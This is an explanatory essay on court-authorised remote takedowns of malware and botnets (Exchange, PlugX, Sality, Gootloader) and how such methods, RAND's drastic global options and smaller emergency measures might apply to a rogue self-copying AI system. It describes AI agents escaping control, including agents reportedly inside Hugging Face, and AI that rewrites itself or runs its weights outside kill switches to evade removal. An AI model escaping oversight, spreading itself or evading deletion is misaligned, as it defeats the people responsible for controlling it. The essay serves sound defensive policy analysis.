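### Web shells on Exchange servers

In January 2021 hackers began using unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to break into organisations' servers. Microsoft attributed the attacks to a state-sponsored group in China. The group left web shells, small scripts that let it return and run commands remotely. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released a patch on 2 March, and other groups then attacked servers whose owners had not installed the patch.

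Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers after warnings from Microsoft and the government, but hundreds remained at the end of March. The FBI told the court that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove them. The web shells had unique file names and locations, which made them hard to find, and some owners lacked the skill to remove them.

The court papers released with the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) describe how the FBI would remove the web shells. FBI staff would open each shell at its web address, enter its password and copy the script as evidence. They would then use the shell to send the server a command to delete that one file. The FBI had tested the command on its own server, where it affected nothing else, and had briefed an outside expert on the code.

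The warrant ran for 14 days from about 9 April, and the FBI carried out the removal on 13 April. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), the operation removed one early group's remaining web shells but did not fix the flaws or look for other malware. This limit was sensible because a narrow command is easier to test, but a hacker could break into the same server again if the owner did nothing.

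### PlugX

PlugX gives hackers remote control of Windows computers. One version, which the FBI attributes to a group working for the Chinese government, also spread through USB drives. In 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the IP address of the server that this version contacted for orders (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). About 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries had contacted the server, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*.

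This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself and no strong check on who was sending it. Sekoia could also have sent new code that cleaned attached USB drives, but the campaign mainly used the simpler command because it was less intrusive. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* explains how the FBI and French police would use it:

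1. An infected computer contacts the server, as PlugX had programmed it to do.
2. The server asks for the computer's internet address, which shows whether it is in the United States.
3. If it is, the server sends the self-delete command.
4. PlugX deletes its files and the settings that start it automatically, stops running, and removes what is left of itself.

The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. A judge issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI needed nine before it finished on 3 January 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

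At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, about ten times the number of computers the FBI cleaned. One computer can use many addresses over time, so these figures don't show what share of infected computers the FBI cleaned. In December the FBI still believed that numerous computers were infected. The command could reach only computers that went online and contacted the server, and an infected USB drive could reinfect a cleaned computer with PlugX.

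Sekoia had worried about the legality of cleaning other people's computers, so it left the decision to national authorities and built a website where they could choose which addresses to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infections and 22 expressed interest in removing them, but only ten went ahead.

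### Routers, Sality and Gootloader in 2026

In April 2026 the FBI went further than deleting files and changed the settings on home and office routers. Russian military intelligence had altered the settings on thousands of them to intercept passwords. The FBI sent commands that restored the settings and closed the route the hackers had used. It tested the commands on the affected models with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and owners could undo the changes by resetting their routers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*.

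The operation against Sality on 31 August is more relevant to self-copying AI. Sality was a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, dating from 2003. It had no central server to seize because the infected machines passed commands to one another. Each machine kept a list of others it could reach, checked them every 40 minutes and dropped those that stopped responding.

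The machines did not verify who joined the network, so the security company CrowdStrike could join it and replace the genuine contacts in their lists with its own computers. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) says this cut the operator off from more than 15,000 infected machines. Sality remained on those machines. It did check digital signatures on the programs it received, which may explain why CrowdStrike isolated the machines instead of sending them a removal tool.

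| | Exchange, 2021 | PlugX, 2024–25 | Sality, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Hundreds; the exact number is secret | About 4,258 in the United States | More than 15,000 worldwide |
| Preparation | 38 days from Microsoft's warning to the warrant | About a year from Sekoia's takeover of the address | Years of work, with Europol's support since 2017 |
| Technical knowledge | Microsoft and the FBI | Sekoia, with French police and the FBI | CrowdStrike |
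| Check for damage | Trial on an FBI server; briefing for an outside expert | FBI test of the built-in command | No published test; the operation changed lists of contacts and deleted no files |
| Left unfixed | The flaws and any other malware | Infected USB drives and computers that did not connect | The malware on every machine |

The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that the partners held weekly calls in the last weeks before the Sality operation. Police from Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also acted against internet domains linked to the botnet.

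The most recent operation targeted Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through hacked websites and used to sell access to ransomware gangs. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced on 12 November 2026 the court-authorised removal of Gootloader from more than 100 servers. The wider campaign cleaned 681 websites across the nine countries involved, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Cleaning the websites protects new visitors but does not repair those computers, so a nonprofit, the Shadowserver Foundation, is helping internet providers find and notify the victims.

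### Would these methods work on an AI system?

In all these operations, investigators knew exactly which software they were targeting. The FBI had observed PlugX since at least 2012, and Sality had communicated the same way for 20 years. Copies of a single AI model might be just as recognisable at first. The most capable models also need powerful servers, so investigators would have fewer places to search. But if an AI system could rewrite its own software, it might no longer match the investigators' description by the time they had tested a way to remove it.

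Human operators already adapt quickly. Krebs on Security reported that a new version of the Kelihos botnet was running within hours of a takedown. But the operators of a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

Officials also need a way to reach the software. When a botnet depends on central servers, seizing them can work on a large scale. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that in March the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices. Backup channels make this harder. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the company and its partners cut all four of the Glassworm botnet's control channels at once in May.

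An agent that uses a hosted model has a similar weak point, because the model's provider can cut it off. Sality's machines could receive no new tasks once they lost contact with their operator, but an isolated agent that runs its own copy of a model might carry on, because the model keeps producing new instructions.

A developer could build a deletion command into the software that runs its model. The command would need a secure digital signature so that others couldn't trigger it, as anyone who controlled one internet address could have done with the deletion command in the PlugX malware. Even a secure command would fail if someone ran the model's weights with different software.

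The American legal basis may not fit AI agents either. The five-district provision requires an investigation into criminal computer damage, such as knowingly sending harmful code. Prosecutors can identify a crime if a person releases a hostile agent on purpose, but they may struggle to show that anyone committed one if an agent escapes from a company by accident. An AI system that rents a server in the ordinary way has not damaged it, so the FBI would probably need another kind of warrant or the cloud provider's help.

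Foreign cooperation would be harder to replace. The FBI limited its PlugX commands to computers in the United States, and most affected countries did not remove the malware even after Sekoia built the tool for them. An AI system that copies itself could spread again from any country that had not removed it.

Speed is a more immediate problem. Even the Exchange operation took more than five weeks to prepare, while OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days in July. Police could save time by drafting warrants, agreeing on foreign contacts and testing removal tools in advance. They could practise on copies of current agents, although they could not test a tool against a system that did not yet exist.

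### RAND's three global options

If police could not remove a dangerous AI system computer by computer, a government might consider more drastic methods. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three of them for the think tank RAND. He assumes that the system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. He considers only options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly on its own, which excludes cutting the power to individual data centres.

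Nuclear warheads detonated high above the Earth would produce electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection.

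A single warhead would produce a field above 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The attacker would also have to space out the pulses so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Nobody can predict how much computing equipment would fail, because that depends on shielding, wiring and the design of each device. The pulses could cripple electricity grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer also warns that an AI system with shielded machines or backups might recover while people were still without power. He concludes that the option may not be viable, and the case against it is even stronger if the threat falls short of human extinction.

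**Shutting down the internet.** This would make it harder for the system to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Many of the companies are outside the United States, so Washington could not simply order them to do it.
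- **Site names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's directory of names, and nine of them have American headquarters. Other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI system might not need the names at all.
- **Cables and exchanges.** Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

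None of these would delete any copies of the AI system. They would disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety, industrial plants and military communications. People fighting the system would have to organise without the internet, and they would lose the connection that every remote removal in this section depended on.

An authority could release software to attack the AI system. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto the same computers and use up the processing power the AI system needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find the system and delete it. These tools would do less harm to infrastructure than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work. But they remain highly speculative, and the software could itself escape control.

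If the designers restricted the program enough to keep it under control, it might be too weak to defeat a less restricted opponent. However, a government could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. Nobody could test the program as thoroughly as the FBI could test PlugX's deletion command, which did the same thing every time. The program would keep changing itself, so officials could not honestly promise that it would leave hospital records alone.

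Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with the hunting software and using the pulse only as a last resort, but he doubts that even this would be enough. He recommends that governments concentrate on preventing an emergency, and that they prepare a coordinated response in advance so that it could consist of many local actions instead of one destructive global one.

### Smaller emergency measures

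Barnett and colleagues include more modest steps in an appendix on emergencies. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could verify their customers, which would make it harder for a rogue AI system to earn money or rent computers. Governments could look for security weaknesses before such a system exploits them, and publicity campaigns could urge people not to help it. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have circuit breakers, which stop a failure in one part from spreading to the rest.

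Most of these measures would be worth having even if the emergency never came. Identity checks also hinder human criminals, and a power grid needs protection from ordinary faults. The measures are weaker against a system already running on stolen computers, which may not need to open an account or earn any money.

If an AI system had spread too widely, Barnett and colleagues suggest further research on electromagnetic pulses, cyber weapons and shutting down parts of the electricity grid. A regional power cut would be far less destructive than a nuclear detonation, and Vermeer would prefer it if officials knew which area to target. But large data centres usually have backup generators, so homes and water pumps might lose power before the AI system did. Officials would need people at the site, or the operator's help, to stop the generators too.

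All of this depends on knowing what is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. Participants identified proper attribution as a key need for shaping the international response. A government that mistakenly blamed another country for such an attack might retaliate against it.

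A week may not be enough. OpenAI, a cooperative owner with extensive records, needed nine days after the July break-in to recognise its own agents.

### Privacy, consent and precedent

People have good reason to object when police enter their computers without asking, even if the aim is to help. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* stresses that the FBI did not inform the owners or get their consent. The government's best reply is that its warrants were narrow. The PlugX warrant let the FBI obtain each computer's internet address and delete the malware, but not copy the owner's files.

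Those limits protect privacy only if the FBI keeps to them, which owners can't easily check. The courts sealed the papers during both operations, and some details of the Exchange case are still secret. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned in August 2024 might not have been told until January 2025. Some owners may never have found out, because the FBI relied partly on internet providers and public announcements to notify them.

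Secrecy is useful because hackers who learned of the operation could have changed the malware before the FBI reached every victim. But it also means nobody represents the owners when the judge considers the warrant. The government invited the outside specialists who helped check the Exchange and router operations. A court could appoint its own engineer to examine the removal command and tell the judge about any risks.

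In the comments on Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), readers debated whether the PlugX operation was necessary. One argued that only an emergency with no other reasonable solution could justify it, and that malware active for years was not an emergency. Another replied that disconnecting infected homes from the internet would leave the malware in place and cut off every other device in the house. The first commenter is right that officials with a year to prepare also have time to warn people. The Exchange case is a better model because the authorities warned owners first and removed only the malware that remained.

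One worry is that each operation makes a more intrusive one easier to justify. In 2021 the FBI deleted single files without fixing the underlying flaws. By 2026 it was changing the settings of private routers to keep hackers out, and iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the owners did not know beforehand. Defenders can answer that the router changes were reversible and approved by a judge. Closing the hackers' route also protected owners better than leaving it open.

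Removing AI models could go much further than removing malware, because some owners would want to keep them. The FBI could reasonably assume that owners would welcome the removal of PlugX, since hardly anyone wants it, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has chosen to run it. The five-district provision would not let the FBI delete that model just because officials considered it dangerous, since no hacker had damaged the computer. If Congress writes emergency powers for AI, it should preserve the distinction between malware and software that owners chose to run, and require a judge's approval, a precisely identified program and an expiry date.

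### How realistic is the emergency?

Vermeer starts from the emergency and does not try to show that it is likely. But the July intrusion, METR's warning about rogue deployments and the British institute's Zero Energy results suggest that some elements of it exist.

But the July agents still depended on OpenAI's servers. A system beyond anyone's control would need its own copy of the weights, enough computing power to run it, and a way to survive while its developer and the police were looking for it. Nothing disclosed about that summer's incidents shows an AI system achieving all three.

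The evidence is strong enough to justify draft warrants, better tracing and joint exercises now, since these cost little and would also help against ordinary malware. It does not justify preparing to disable the internet or power grids on the mere suspicion that an AI system has escaped.
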